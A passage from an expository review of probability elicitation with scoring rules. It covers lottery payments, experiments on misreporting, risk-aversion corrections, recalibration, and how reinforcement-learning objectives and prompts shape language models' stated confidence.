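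Later work broadened the method. Hossain and Okui named the binarized scoring rule and showed that it can elicit a mean or a median as well as a probability, depending on how the rule measures error. Schlag and van der Weele added variances and covariances. Sandroni and Shmaya applied the principle to psychologist Drazen Prelec's "truth serum", which pays people for honest opinions on questions that have no verifiable answer. Its payoffs are unbounded, so they suggest a bounded version.

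In 1999, Reinhard Selten and colleagues gave experimenters reason to doubt the method when they found that people paid in lottery tickets departed even further from risk neutrality than people paid in money. Their result concerned choices in general, so it left open whether the method would work for scoring rules.

### Experiments that favor the lottery

Hossain and Okui compared the two kinds of payment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the exact mix of colors among 100 balls and stated the chance that a randomly drawn ball would have a given color. After ten practice rounds, each student made one paid report under the quadratic score and another under its binarized version. The expected payment for an honest report was the same under both.

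Reports were more accurate under the binarized rule than under the quadratic score. When the true probability rose by 10 percentage points, the average report rose by 8.4 points under the quadratic score and 9.2 under the binarized rule. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 13 points under the quadratic score and about 10 under the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui report an improvement of 8 points because they take the square root of the difference between the average squared errors, rather than subtracting one typical error from the other. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to one half under the quadratic score, though the joint test for this was only marginally significant. The study found no sign of this pattern under the binarized rule.

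A second experiment tested the explanation by having 62 students in Hong Kong estimate a company's earnings from ten forecasts. The possible earnings were distributed symmetrically, so even a risk-averse person should have reported the average under both rules. As expected, accuracy was about the same under both.

Each student in Japan had seen both rules, which may have made the purpose of the experiment obvious. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) therefore tested each rule on a separate group of 60 people at the University of Melbourne. Participants saw urns in which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 of the 100 balls were red. The table gives the average distance between the reported and true probabilities, leaving out the urn with 50 red balls.

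| Participants | Quadratic score | Binarized score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Risk neutral | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Risk seeking | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Only the difference for risk-averse people was statistically significant. The theory predicts that the binarized rule should also make risk seekers more accurate, but there were just 17 of them, so the test was imprecise. Erkal and colleagues also kept every report, whereas Hossain and Okui left out some they considered abnormal.

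Even so, the lottery didn't produce fully honest reports. Honest reports for these four urns would have been 0.325 away from one half on average. Risk-averse people's reports were 0.25 away under the binarized rule and 0.19 away under the quadratic score. Risk-neutral people's reports were 0.23 away under the binarized rule, so something other than risk aversion must also pull reports toward the middle.

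In a 2014 study, Glenn Harrison and co-authors compared the lottery with a statistical correction for risk aversion. According to Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, the binarized rule did about as well as corrected quadratic scores, and both did better than uncorrected ones.

### When people see the incentives

These comparisons show that the lottery can improve on the quadratic score, but not that its incentives make people honest, since people might report accurately just because someone asked them to. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this by varying how much participants knew about the incentives.

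Students in Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then stated that chance. The experimenters told every group that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw on screen how each possible report would change the chance of winning under each outcome. A second group had the same display and a calculator for the overall chance of winning. A third group saw none of these numbers. A fourth read a description of the procedure at the start and saw no numbers afterward. The procedure compared the report with two random draws. A participant won if the event happened and the report was above the smaller draw, or if the event didn't happen and the report was below the larger one. This gives the same chances of winning as the quadratic formula but can be described without squares.

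The table gives the share of reports that differed from the stated chance.

| Information about incentives | All reports | True chance of 50% | Other chances | Other chances, shifted toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Numbers and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

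Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of misreporting. The false reports in the first group were off by an average of 17 percentage points. Another group learned their chances of winning only after each round, and their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, because participants' choices between gambles and sure amounts didn't predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues suggest that people look at each outcome separately. Moving a report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the likelier urn was picked and raises it by 15 points if the other was. This looks like a good trade if you forget that the first case is four times as likely. One participant explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. When the likelier urn has an 80% chance of being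 picked, reporting 80% gives an 84% overall chance of winning the same $8, so reporting 50% is no safer, even though it feels safe.

The calculator reduced misreporting, but the rate remained well above that of the group that saw no numbers. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among 11 pairs of winning chances, without mentioning beliefs. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the chance of one outcome was 20%, about half chose a pair that corresponded to reporting a chance closer to 50%.

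Such errors can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimated how they ranked in a group of four. When participants saw no numbers about the incentives, men put their chance of being first about 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did. The gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, when participants saw those numbers. Researchers using the second version would have concluded that confidence didn't differ between men and women.

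### Later tests

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center. That makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether the result would hold with other participants or a different screen.

Healy and Kagel found far fewer errors in a new experiment. One group used the binarized quadratic score, another used the list version of Karni's mechanism, and a third saw no numbers. When the true chance was 60%, 97% of individuals under the binarized score reported it correctly, compared with 92% in each of the other groups. For a coin flip, 85% were correct under the binarized score and 92% to 94% in the other groups. These questions may have been too easy to reveal the problem. A chance of 60% is already close to one half, and Danz and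 colleagues had found a stronger pull toward one half at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%. But they had also found errors in a quarter of reports when the true chance was exactly 50%, so the choice of probabilities can't explain the whole difference between the experiments.

The interface may matter. Danz and colleagues used a slider that updated the chances as participants moved it, whereas Healy and Kagel had people type a number. When Healy and Kagel ran a modified version of the Pittsburgh experiment online, with about 100 people in each of five groups, the results were sensitive to the interface.

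Participants also answered in pairs and discussed their reports by chat, which let the researchers look for deliberate misreporting. The chats showed that 18 of 61 pairs under the binarized score tried out reports to raise their chances of winning or reported something different from a belief they had stated, compared with 5 of 61 pairs under Karni's mechanism.

One test used a rule that rewards exaggeration. If someone reported a probability of r, their chance of winning was r if the event happened and 1 − r if it didn't, so anyone who believed 60% should have reported 100%. Yet 90% of individuals reported 60%. Honest reports under a proper rule are therefore weak evidence that the rule caused them.

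If incentives do so little, asking without paying may be enough. In an online experiment where people reported probabilities they had been given, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found no difference in average accuracy between the binarized rule, a version of Karni's mechanism and a flat fee. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that reports were less accurate under the binarized rule than when the questions were unpaid. Karni's mechanism also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made fewer errors under Karni's mechanism, but not under the binarized rule.

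All these tests mainly asked people to repeat or recognize a known probability. Payment could be more useful when forming a belief takes work or when the reporter has a reason to lie. Danz and colleagues also included a harder task, asking participants to update the probability after seeing colored balls. Showing the incentives still raised the share of reports at exactly 50% from 2.9% to 11.6%.

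### Lottery rewards in training

The difficulties people have with compound lotteries don't carry over to a training algorithm, because it doesn't need to understand the rule. The program calculates the score for a stated confidence and gives a reward of 1 with probability equal to the score, and 0 otherwise. For a given report and outcome, the average reward is still the score, so the expected update of an ordinary policy gradient doesn't change.

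If the algorithm is already risk neutral, the lottery only adds noise. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and training has to favor a report of 0.80 over one of 0.85. Their expected scores differ by 0.0025. If the reward is the score itself and each comparison scores both reports on the same outcome, about 256 comparisons bring the standard error of the average difference down to 0.0025. With a separate lottery draw for each report, this takes about 22,000 comparisons. Using the same random number for both reports reduces that to about 4,900, because most draws then give both reports the same reward.

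The lottery is useful when training applies a nonlinear increasing function f to the rewards. Each lottery reward is either 0 or 1, so f can produce only two values, f(0) and f(1), and a straight line through those two points gives the same results as f. Applying f therefore changes the size of the updates but not the best report. For example, if training maximizes the average of e^score and the true probability is 0.8, the best report is 0.90, but a lottery reward brings it back to 0.80.

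Even with lottery rewards, a curved function of a question's average reward still acts on the score, because averaging the zeros and ones over many draws gives back the score. The next table adds lottery rewards to the objectives discussed earlier. The true probability is again 0.8, each response has its own draw, and the model gives many responses to each question.

| What training maximizes | Outcome varies: score | Outcome varies: lottery | Shared outcome: score | Shared outcome: lottery |
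|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average of e^reward | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average of the worst half of all rewards | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of each question's average reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jiang and colleagues' objective, β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

A lottery can introduce a distortion, as the last row shows. The exponential and the logarithm in Jiang and colleagues' objective normally cancel when all responses to a question share one outcome. With a separate draw for each response, the rewards can differ, so the two no longer cancel. The objective becomes the average of log(1 + (e − 1)·score), which is concave in the score, like the utility function of a risk-averse reporter.

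### Lottery rewards and GRPO

The lottery doesn't reliably correct the distortion from GRPO's standard-deviation normalization either, because the standard deviation of the rewards still depends on the outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, all the responses to a forecasting question report about 0.8, and the group is large. If the event happens, 96% of responses win, and the standard deviation is √(0.96 × 0.04), or 0.196. If it doesn't happen, 36% win, and the standard deviation is 0.48. Normalization weights the outcomes by 0.8/0.196 and 0.2/0.48, so the effective target is 0.91. That is closer to the true probability than the target of 0.94 without a lottery, but still too high.

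Reports then rise, although they no longer run all the way to 1. Since every response now wins or loses, the result that the earlier discussion credited to Davis and Recht applies, and in a large group training maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√score). For the quadratic score, the best report satisfies

(2r − r²)/(1 − r²) = [p/(1 − p)]²

This gives a report of 0.97 at p = 0.8, 0.76 at p = 0.6, and an honest 0.5 at p = 0.5.

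Group size strongly affects how honest the reports are. With two responses, the advantages are nonzero only when one wins and the other loses, in which case the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The first response's expected advantage is the chance that only it wins minus the chance that only the other does. This equals the difference between their scores, so the expected update favors exactly honest reports. Larger groups push reports too high. When p = 0.8 and the reports stay close together, they settle at about 0.81 in groups of four and 0.84 in groups of eight.

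In small groups, a lottery would remove most of the distortion but add a lot of noise. If eight responses each have a 96% chance of winning, all eight win 72% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the group. A developer who controls the algorithm can get honest incentives without that noise by leaving out the division. The lottery makes more sense for someone who has to use a training system that transforms individual rewards in an unknown way.

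### Lottery prizes in a prompt

A prompt might offer the model a lottery for computing power or points in a game, with a chance of winning equal to its score. This works only if the model prefers winning to losing. A model that is indifferent has no best report, and one that prefers losing should report 0 when it believes the probability is 0.8, because that minimizes its chance of winning. Some models may also refuse to take part. In the Rethink Priorities tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about gambling with its own tokens.

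The model also has to trust the draw. As with direct payments, a uniform doubt about whether the prize is real doesn't change the best report. Distrusting large sums more than small ones no longer matters, because a binarized score offers only one size of prize. Doubts about the randomness are more damaging. A model that expects to win whenever the stated chance of winning is above one half, and to lose otherwise, would expect to win in both outcomes by reporting any probability between 0.30 and 0.70, such as 0.5.

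The human experiments suggest that showing a model the table of chances could help if the model calculates but do harm if it answers without reasoning. A model that calculates can work out the overall chance of winning for each report, as most newer models do with simple gambles, so it needs the calculator that Danz and colleagues provided less. A model that answers without reasoning might imitate the people who settled for a certain 75% chance. An honest answer would also prove little by itself, because a model may simply repeat its belief whatever the rule rewards, as people did under the rule that rewarded exaggeration.

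Lottery prizes could also make the threshold rule easier to interpret. Under the ordinary rule, abstaining earns t points for certain, and a model with θ = 2 needs a confidence of 0.73 to answer when t is 0.5. If abstaining instead gives a probability t of earning 1 point, the same prize as for a right answer, the model compares its chance of being right with t, and θ no longer affects the choice. If a model still abstained at a confidence of 0.7, a curved utility function over points couldn't be the reason. The model would have to be underconfident, averse to relying on its own judgment, or unresponsive to the numbers.

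## Adjusting the payment or the report for a known risk attitude

A payer who uses lottery tickets doesn't need to know the reporter's utility function. A payer who does know it can instead change the payments so that honesty becomes the best strategy, or keep an ordinary scoring rule and work back from the report to the belief. Recalibration ignores risk attitudes and corrects reports by comparing them with known outcomes.

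### Paying through the inverse of the utility function

The tailored rules described earlier pass a proper score through the inverse of the reporter's utility function, so that the utility of each payment equals the score. Robert Winkler suggested this in 1969. Liu and Saona add that the score has to stay within the range of the utility function, a condition they trace to a 2010 paper. With exponential utility and θ = 2, for example, utility never exceeds 0.5, so no payment can match a score of 0.96.

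Rescaling the score solves this problem. If S is a proper score between 0 and 1, the payer can set the payment z so that its utility is S times the utility of the top payment, which counts as one unit. For exponential utility, this gives

z = −(1/θ) log[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))S]

With θ = 2, a score of 0.96 becomes a payment of 0.89, and a score of 0.36 becomes 0.19. The table compares the ordinary quadratic payments with the adjusted ones for a reporter with θ = 2 and a belief of 0.8. The reporter prefers the report with the highest certainty equivalent.

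| Report | Ordinary payments | Certainty equivalent | Adjusted payments | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 or 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.89 or 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 or 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.74 or 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 either way | 0.75 | 0.52 either way | 0.52 |

The adjustment lowers middling payments more than high ones, which makes playing safe less attractive. Each adjusted payment is also the sure amount this reporter would accept in place of a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the score. Paying that amount directly, with no random draw, gives the same incentives as the binarized rule, but only if the payer has the right θ.

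### Rules that suit one risk attitude and rules that suit all

Liu and Saona characterize every rule that is proper for a reporter with a given positive θ. Their result resembles Savage's, but the curve bends the other way. Take any positive concave function G of the probability, with slope g(r) at the report, and pay

s(r, x) = −(1/θ) log[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)]

The proof replaces each payment s with e^(−θs). Maximizing the certainty equivalent is the same as minimizing the average of these transformed payments. For a given report, that average is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and the honest report is the one whose line is lowest at the reporter's belief. The adjusted quadratic rule with θ = 2 comes from G(r) = 1 − 0.865[1 − r(1 − r)]. At r = 0.8, the tangent to this curve has height 0.170 at 1 and 0.689 at 0. Taking the logarithm of each height and dividing by −2 gives the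 payments of 0.89 and 0.19. The result extends to any finite number of outcomes, and the rules approach ordinary proper ones as θ approaches zero.

A smooth rule of this kind works for only one value of θ. Suppose that raising the report slightly changes the two payments, s₁ and s₀, at the rates s₁′ and s₀′. For honesty to be best at belief p, the effects on expected utility must cancel:

p·s₁′·e^(−θs₁) + (1 − p)·s₀′·e^(−θs₀) = 0

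If the rates aren't zero, this equation can hold for two different values of θ only if s₁ = s₀. But if the two payments were equal over a range of reports, they would rise or fall together, and their effects couldn't cancel. A smooth rule that is proper for both θ = 1 and θ = 1.1 must therefore pay the same amount whatever the report.

Rules with jumps do little better. Liu and Saona prove that, leaving aside reports of 0 and 1, a rule that is proper for every positive θ can reveal at most which side of one half the belief is on. Either the payments don't depend on the report, or the rule pays a fixed higher amount when the outcome rated likelier occurs and a fixed lower amount otherwise. This is because an extremely risk-averse reporter considers only the lower of the two possible payments. If that lower payment varied between reports, such a reporter would always choose the report where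 it is highest. Lambert's earlier result allowed for utility functions of any shape. Liu and Saona show that knowing the shape is exponential doesn't help unless the payer also knows θ.

### Risk aversion and the incentive to gather information

An honest report is of little use if the reporter hasn't done the research. Liu and Saona measure a rule's incentive for research by the highest cost at which research is still worthwhile. In their example, a project has an even chance of success, and research would move an analyst's estimate of that chance to 0.75 or 0.25. The rule pays 1 if the outcome the analyst rated more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, so research raises the chance of payment from 50% to 75%.

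A risk-neutral analyst would pay up to 0.25 for the research. At θ = 0.69 the limit rises to 0.263, because research also makes the payment less uncertain. By the same formula, the limit falls to 0.24 at θ = 2 and to 0.07 at θ = 10. An extremely risk-averse analyst cares only about the worst case, which is no payment with or without research.

The rule that best motivates research reveals less about the analyst's belief than some other rules do. Liu and Saona prove that, if payments must stay between 0 and 1, some rule with only two pairs of payments gives the strongest incentive. One pair applies to reports above the analyst's starting belief and the other to reports below it, so the payer learns only whether the research raised or lowered that belief. Under Liu and Saona's formula, with a starting belief of 0.25 and θ = 2, a report above 0.25 earns 1 if the event happens and 0.43 if it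 doesn't. A report below 0.25 earns 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't.

In the example with an even chance of success, an analyst with θ = 2 would pay 0.24 for research under the two-payment rule, 0.083 under the adjusted quadratic score and 0.034 under the ordinary quadratic score. Adjusting the quadratic score therefore makes the report honest and more than doubles the incentive to do research.

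### Misjudging the risk attitude

The payer may have the wrong θ. The next table shows the reports of people who all believe 0.8 but have different risk attitudes. The last column shows the result of keeping the ordinary score and correcting the report afterward with the earlier formula, logit p = logit r + θ(2r − 1). The payment adjustment and the report correction both assume θ = 2.

| Actual θ | Ordinary score | Adjusted payments | Ordinary score, corrected afterward |
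|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Overestimating risk aversion can do more harm than ignoring it. With adjusted payments, a person with θ = 1 goes from understating the probability by 0.08 to overstating it by 0.11. A risk-neutral person would report about 0.81 or 0.19 for a fair coin, because the adjusted rule makes safe reports too unattractive.

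In these cases, correcting the report afterward leaves smaller errors. The correction is also easier to revise, because the payer can redo the calculation if a better estimate of θ becomes available, whereas adjusted payments have already changed what people reported.

### Correcting reports with the help of known odds

The correction afterward works for any known utility function, not just an exponential one. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *Appendix E. Algebraic Elaborations*, give the formula for a report r above one half under the quadratic score:

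belief = r / [r + (1 − r) × u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0))]

This is the condition for the best report, solved for the belief. In their example, marginal utility is proportional to the payment raised to the power −1.26, so a report of 0.67 corresponds to a belief of 0.79. If the reporter also weights probabilities, 0.79 is the decision weight, and the payer has to undo the weighting to recover the belief. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the belief would be about 0.95. The payer can therefore infer very different beliefs from the same report, depending on the theory of choice.

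*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), by Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker, corrects people's reports without choosing a theory of why they differ from beliefs. Each person first reports on events with known probabilities under the same scoring rule, and researchers draw the curve that relates the reports to those probabilities. They then read the curve backward to correct later reports. For example, if someone reports 70% for events with an 80% chance, researchers treat a report of 70% about anything else as a belief of 80%. The correction is the same whether risk aversion, probability weighting or something else produced the gap.

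*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, describes a two-part experiment. Participants first judged 100 statements about share prices. They saw a graph of a real share's price from January to June of an unnamed year and stated the probability that the price on December 31 was in a marked range. They then judged 20 statements about the roll of two ten-sided dice, for example that the result would be between 1 and 25. After typing a number, they saw the two possible scores and could change their answer.

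The researchers paid one group the score for a single statement, chosen at random, and two other groups the sum of all 120 scores. Either payment could be up to €20. Someone who honestly reported 80% for events with an 80% chance would face a standard deviation of €4.80 in the single payment, but only about €0.44 in the total if the events were independent. A person who cares about total earnings therefore has much less reason to give a safer report when every score counts. For one of the two groups paid for all 120 scores, the instructions also replaced "probability judgment" with "number".

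The experiment showed that the correction was feasible and could recover beliefs from reports other than 50%. But the curve is flat at 50%, where reports bunched, so a report of 50% corresponds to a range of beliefs instead of a single one. Kothiyal and colleagues designed their comonotonic rule to remove this flat stretch.

### An earlier test with hidden percentages

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, built the curve by having people choose among 21 gambles instead of asking them for a probability. Each gamble offered the two payments that the quadratic score would give for some report. They told people the odds of the two payments but not which report each gamble matched. If a person facing odds of 80% to 20% picked the gamble that matched a report of 70%, the researchers concluded that this person would report 70% when they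 believed 80%.

Each participant made nine such choices, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. The researchers joined each participant's results with straight lines and used the resulting curve to convert reports into beliefs. For one participant, a report of 70% became 65%, and a report of 100% became 95%. They excluded three of the 21 participants because those participants' curves fell in places, so the same report could match more than one belief.

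In the main task, participants saw 20 tosses of a coin and judged whether it was fair or tended to repeat its previous result. On average, they reported a 60.8% probability that it tended to repeat, whereas the correct probability was 45.9%. Correcting for risk attitudes and probability weighting lowered the average only to 60.3%, so nearly all the error was in what people believed, not in how they responded to the scoring rule. The corrections may have been small because each report could earn at most about $0.56.

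Both versions of the method assume that people treat known odds and their own uncertainty alike. Armantier and Treich's dice experiment casts doubt on this, because the slope of reports against true probabilities was 0.74 for simple events but only 0.49 for harder ones. If the slope from the simple events were used to correct reports on the harder ones, the corrected beliefs would be only about two thirds as far from one half as the true probabilities. For example, a harder event with a true probability of 0.7 would lead to a report of about 0.60 and a corrected belief of about 0.63.

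### Estimating the belief and the risk attitude together

In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (2010), Andersen, Fountain and colleagues used separate tasks to measure risk attitudes and beliefs, then estimated both in one statistical model. In the experiment, 140 students at the University of Central Florida each made 45 choices between gambles with stated odds and prizes of up to $100. They also reported probabilities under a scoring rule that paid up to $100. One question was whether a randomly chosen man in the room would score higher than a randomly chosen woman on a test of reading emotions from eyes. Others concerned the 2008 US presidential election, which was about a week away.

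The estimation starts with a formula for utility that contains unknown parameters. For any values of these parameters, the formula predicts how likely a person is to choose each gamble. Given a value for the person's belief, it also predicts their report. A computer then searches for the parameter values and belief that make all the observed choices and reports most likely. The model allows for mistakes, so one odd choice doesn't rule out values that otherwise fit well.

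Joint estimation shows how uncertainty about risk attitudes affects the estimated belief. A report of 67% equals the belief only if the reporter is risk neutral. Under exponential utility, if the gambles show only that θ is between 0 and 2, the belief could be anywhere from 67% to 80%. If slight risk seeking (θ = −0.5) is also possible, the range extends down to 63%.

The two tasks don't have to use the same format, and researchers can even measure risk attitudes in a different group from the same population. The method also works with some improper rules. Half the participants faced a linear rule, under which a risk-neutral person would report only 0 or 1. A sufficiently risk-averse person gives less extreme answers, from which researchers can work back to the belief. With exponential utility and payments of r or 1 − r, the best report is

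r = 1/2 + logit p / (2θ)

as long as this is between 0 and 1. At θ = 2, a belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.85. At θ = 1, it leads to a report of 1, as does every belief above 0.73, so those beliefs can no longer be told apart.

To get this flexibility, the researchers have to assume a theory of choice, and the beliefs that Andersen and colleagues inferred depended significantly on which theory they assumed.

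Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) offer a way to check corrected reports in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, an earlier version of the 2014 comparison mentioned in the discussion of lottery payments. They paid one group in money and another in chances of winning a prize. After they corrected the first group's reports for risk aversion, the estimated beliefs matched the second group's average uncorrected reports. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods rest on partly different assumptions. But it is between group averages, so it doesn't show that either method recovers an individual's belief.

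### When beliefs and utilities can't be separated

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler studied the general limits of such methods in a 1980s paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999). The paper compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If the expert's utility is linear in money, all three reveal the expert's belief. If utility is curved and the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still reveal the belief, but scoring rules and promissory notes do so only in the limit, as the payments shrink toward zero. If utility is curved and the expert does have a stake, all three methods can fail.

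Even if a payer knows θ exactly, a stake the payer doesn't know about can still distort the report. Suppose the payer adjusts the quadratic payments correctly for θ = 1, but the reporter will also gain one unit from elsewhere if the event happens. The stake divides the odds in the report by e, so a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.60, just as it does when the payment is a lottery.

A curve based on dice also fails to capture a participant's stake in the outcome, because nobody has a stake in the dice. Offerman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking about unnamed shares in unnamed years. The problem is harder to avoid with an election, since some participants may have jobs or bets that depend on the result. The payer could solve it by measuring the stake and including it in the calculation, but would have to know about the stake first.

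### Adjusting rewards and prompts for a model

In training, the developer may know the curve exactly, because it is part of the algorithm. Suppose training maximizes the average of e^reward. If the reward is the quadratic score S, the best report for an event with a probability of 0.8 is 0.90. The developer can instead use log[1 + (e − 1)S] as the reward. The exponential then undoes the logarithm, and the best report is 0.80. That report earns 0.97 if the event happens and 0.48 if it doesn't. A lottery reward would also make the honest report the best one, but with far more noise.

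The developer also has to know where the algorithm takes averages. If training maximizes the logarithm of each question's average reward, and all responses to a question share one outcome, then e^S is the right reward. If outcomes vary between responses, the logarithm doesn't distort the report, and using e^S would push it from 0.80 to 0.90. GRPO's standard-deviation normalization isn't equivalent to a utility function, so no adjustment based on one corrects it.

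Adjusting the payments stated in a prompt is riskier. Measured risk attitudes vary with the amount, the wording and who receives the payment, so a θ estimated in one setting may be wrong in another. Many of the newest models are close to risk neutral about tokens. If such a model maximized its expected payment under a rule adjusted for θ = 2, it would state 0.97 for a belief of 0.8. Adjusting the stated payments has no effect on a model that ignores them.

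### Copying the stated odds

Known odds may not show how to correct a model's reports. If a prompt states that an event has an 80% chance and then asks for its probability, the model can simply copy the 80%. A correction curve fitted to such answers would leave the model's reports unchanged, even if the model understates its confidence whenever it has to judge for itself. People copy stated odds too, as most participants did when Healy and Kagel used a scoring rule that rewarded exaggeration.

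Asking for a "number", as Offerman and colleagues did in one group, removes one cue to copy the stated odds but leaves them in view. Sonnemans and Offerman's gambles protect better against copying, because no option carries a percentage that matches the odds. A model could still calculate each gamble's expected value and pick the highest. The curve would then describe how the model calculates with stated odds, which may differ from how it forms confidence in its own answers.

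Researchers could instead show the model a list of past outcomes and let it infer the odds, so that it has no percentage to copy. However, Ge and colleagues found that models moved away from expected value when they had to infer the odds. A gap between the report and the true frequency could come from a poor estimate as well as from a risk attitude, and the correction would not separate the two.

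### What recalibration can and can't correct

Recalibration doesn't require a theory of choice or an estimate of θ. If events happen 80% of the time after a model reports 0.67, the developer replaces 0.67 with 0.80. This corrects the total error, whatever its cause. Recalibration alone can't distinguish a risk-averse model that believes 0.80 from a risk-neutral one that believes 0.67.

In the coin experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman wanted to know what people believed, so they did not correct the mistaken belief of 60.3%. Recalibration would have moved the reports toward the actual frequency of repeating coins. Those adjusted reports would be more useful for forecasting, but they would not show what the participants believed.

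With exponential utility, temperature scaling exactly undoes risk aversion under the logarithmic score but not under the quadratic score. Under the quadratic score with θ = 2, a temperature of 2 is right for beliefs near one half. But a model with a belief of 0.99 reports 0.94, and doubling the log-odds of that report gives 0.996. The developer would then expect one error in about 280 cases when the true rate is one in 100. A more flexible curve can avoid this, given enough data.

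A user who only needs an accurate probability can ignore the cause of the error if the questions, the prompt and the incentives stay the same, but the cause matters once the incentives change. Two reporters could give the same reports across the whole range under the quadratic score, even though one has calibrated beliefs and θ = 2 while the other is risk neutral and has underconfident beliefs. In this example, a developer fits one recalibration curve to both and then changes the incentives. The event happens 80% of the time in every row of the table.

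| Incentives | Risk-averse reporter: report | After recalibration | Underconfident reporter: report | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Payments cut to a tenth | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Payments ten times as large | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

If the incentives change, the recalibration curve still works for the underconfident reporter, whose reports don't depend on them, but it no longer works for the risk-averse reporter. Cutting the payments makes the risk-averse reporter's statements more honest, and the old curve then turns them into overconfident ones. A developer who recalibrates a model on test questions with no stated stakes could have the same problem when users attach rewards or penalties to its answers.

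Recalibration also can't show whether a model is honest. The underconfident reporter sincerely states 0.67 and needs better beliefs, perhaps through more practice with feedback. The risk-averse reporter already has accurate beliefs but states 0.67 because the scoring rule makes that worthwhile, so different payments would change its reports. A valid measure of the risk attitude would distinguish the two cases. If correcting for it moves the report from 0.67 to 0.80, the incentives explain the whole error, and if the report stays at 0.67, the belief is wrong. A corrected report of 0.74, which θ = 1 would give, would mean that both contribute.

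## Testing stated confidence against choices without assuming a utility function

Lottery payments, adjusted payments and corrected reports all rely on an incentive that the reporter cares about. Yamin and colleagues offer no incentive and don't need to know the model's utility function. They ask a model for the probability of an event, separately ask it to make a decision that depends on the event, and check whether someone who sincerely held the stated probability could have made that decision. When people state a belief, it can change what they do next. The method suits language models because researchers can ask the two questions in separate conversations, so neither answer influences the other.

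### A near-rational decision maker

An expected utility maximizer with a given belief makes the same choice every time, unless two actions are equally good. A language model may answer the same question differently from one sample to the next, so Yamin and colleagues use a looser standard. Their near-rational decision maker chooses how often to take each action. If p is the belief and u(a, x) is the utility of action a when the outcome is x, the frequencies q maximize

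Σ q(a)·[p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0)] − C(q)

The sum is expected utility. C can be any strictly convex function of the frequencies, and it allows the decision maker to sometimes take an action other than the best one. For example, one choice of C makes better actions more likely than worse ones, and another makes the decision maker reluctant to depart from a default policy. The researchers don't specify u or C, but test whether some u and C could fit the data.

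### When an action reveals more than the report

In this formula, the facts of a case affect the choice only through the belief p. Among cases with the same p, knowing the action should therefore not help predict the outcome. Yamin and colleagues test whether the report is sufficient by checking whether this holds among cases with the same stated probability.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill and 60 as healthy. Of the 40, 24 have the disease, compared with 6 of the 60. The model could evidently tell the patients apart, although it gave them all the same probability. A decision maker who believed 30% in every case might also give a mixture of diagnoses, but then about 30% of each group would be ill. Replacing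 the stated 30% with 60% for the first group and 10% for the second lowers the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.15, a reduction of 29%.

Loss aversion and probability weighting can't explain such a failure. They change how much the decision maker values each action at a given belief, but if it holds the same belief about two patients, it still values the actions the same way for both and so chooses each action with the same frequency. The proof relies only on this property, so it also covers risk aversion as prospect theory describes it. Unlike the correction of reports, the test doesn't require choosing a theory of risk attitudes.

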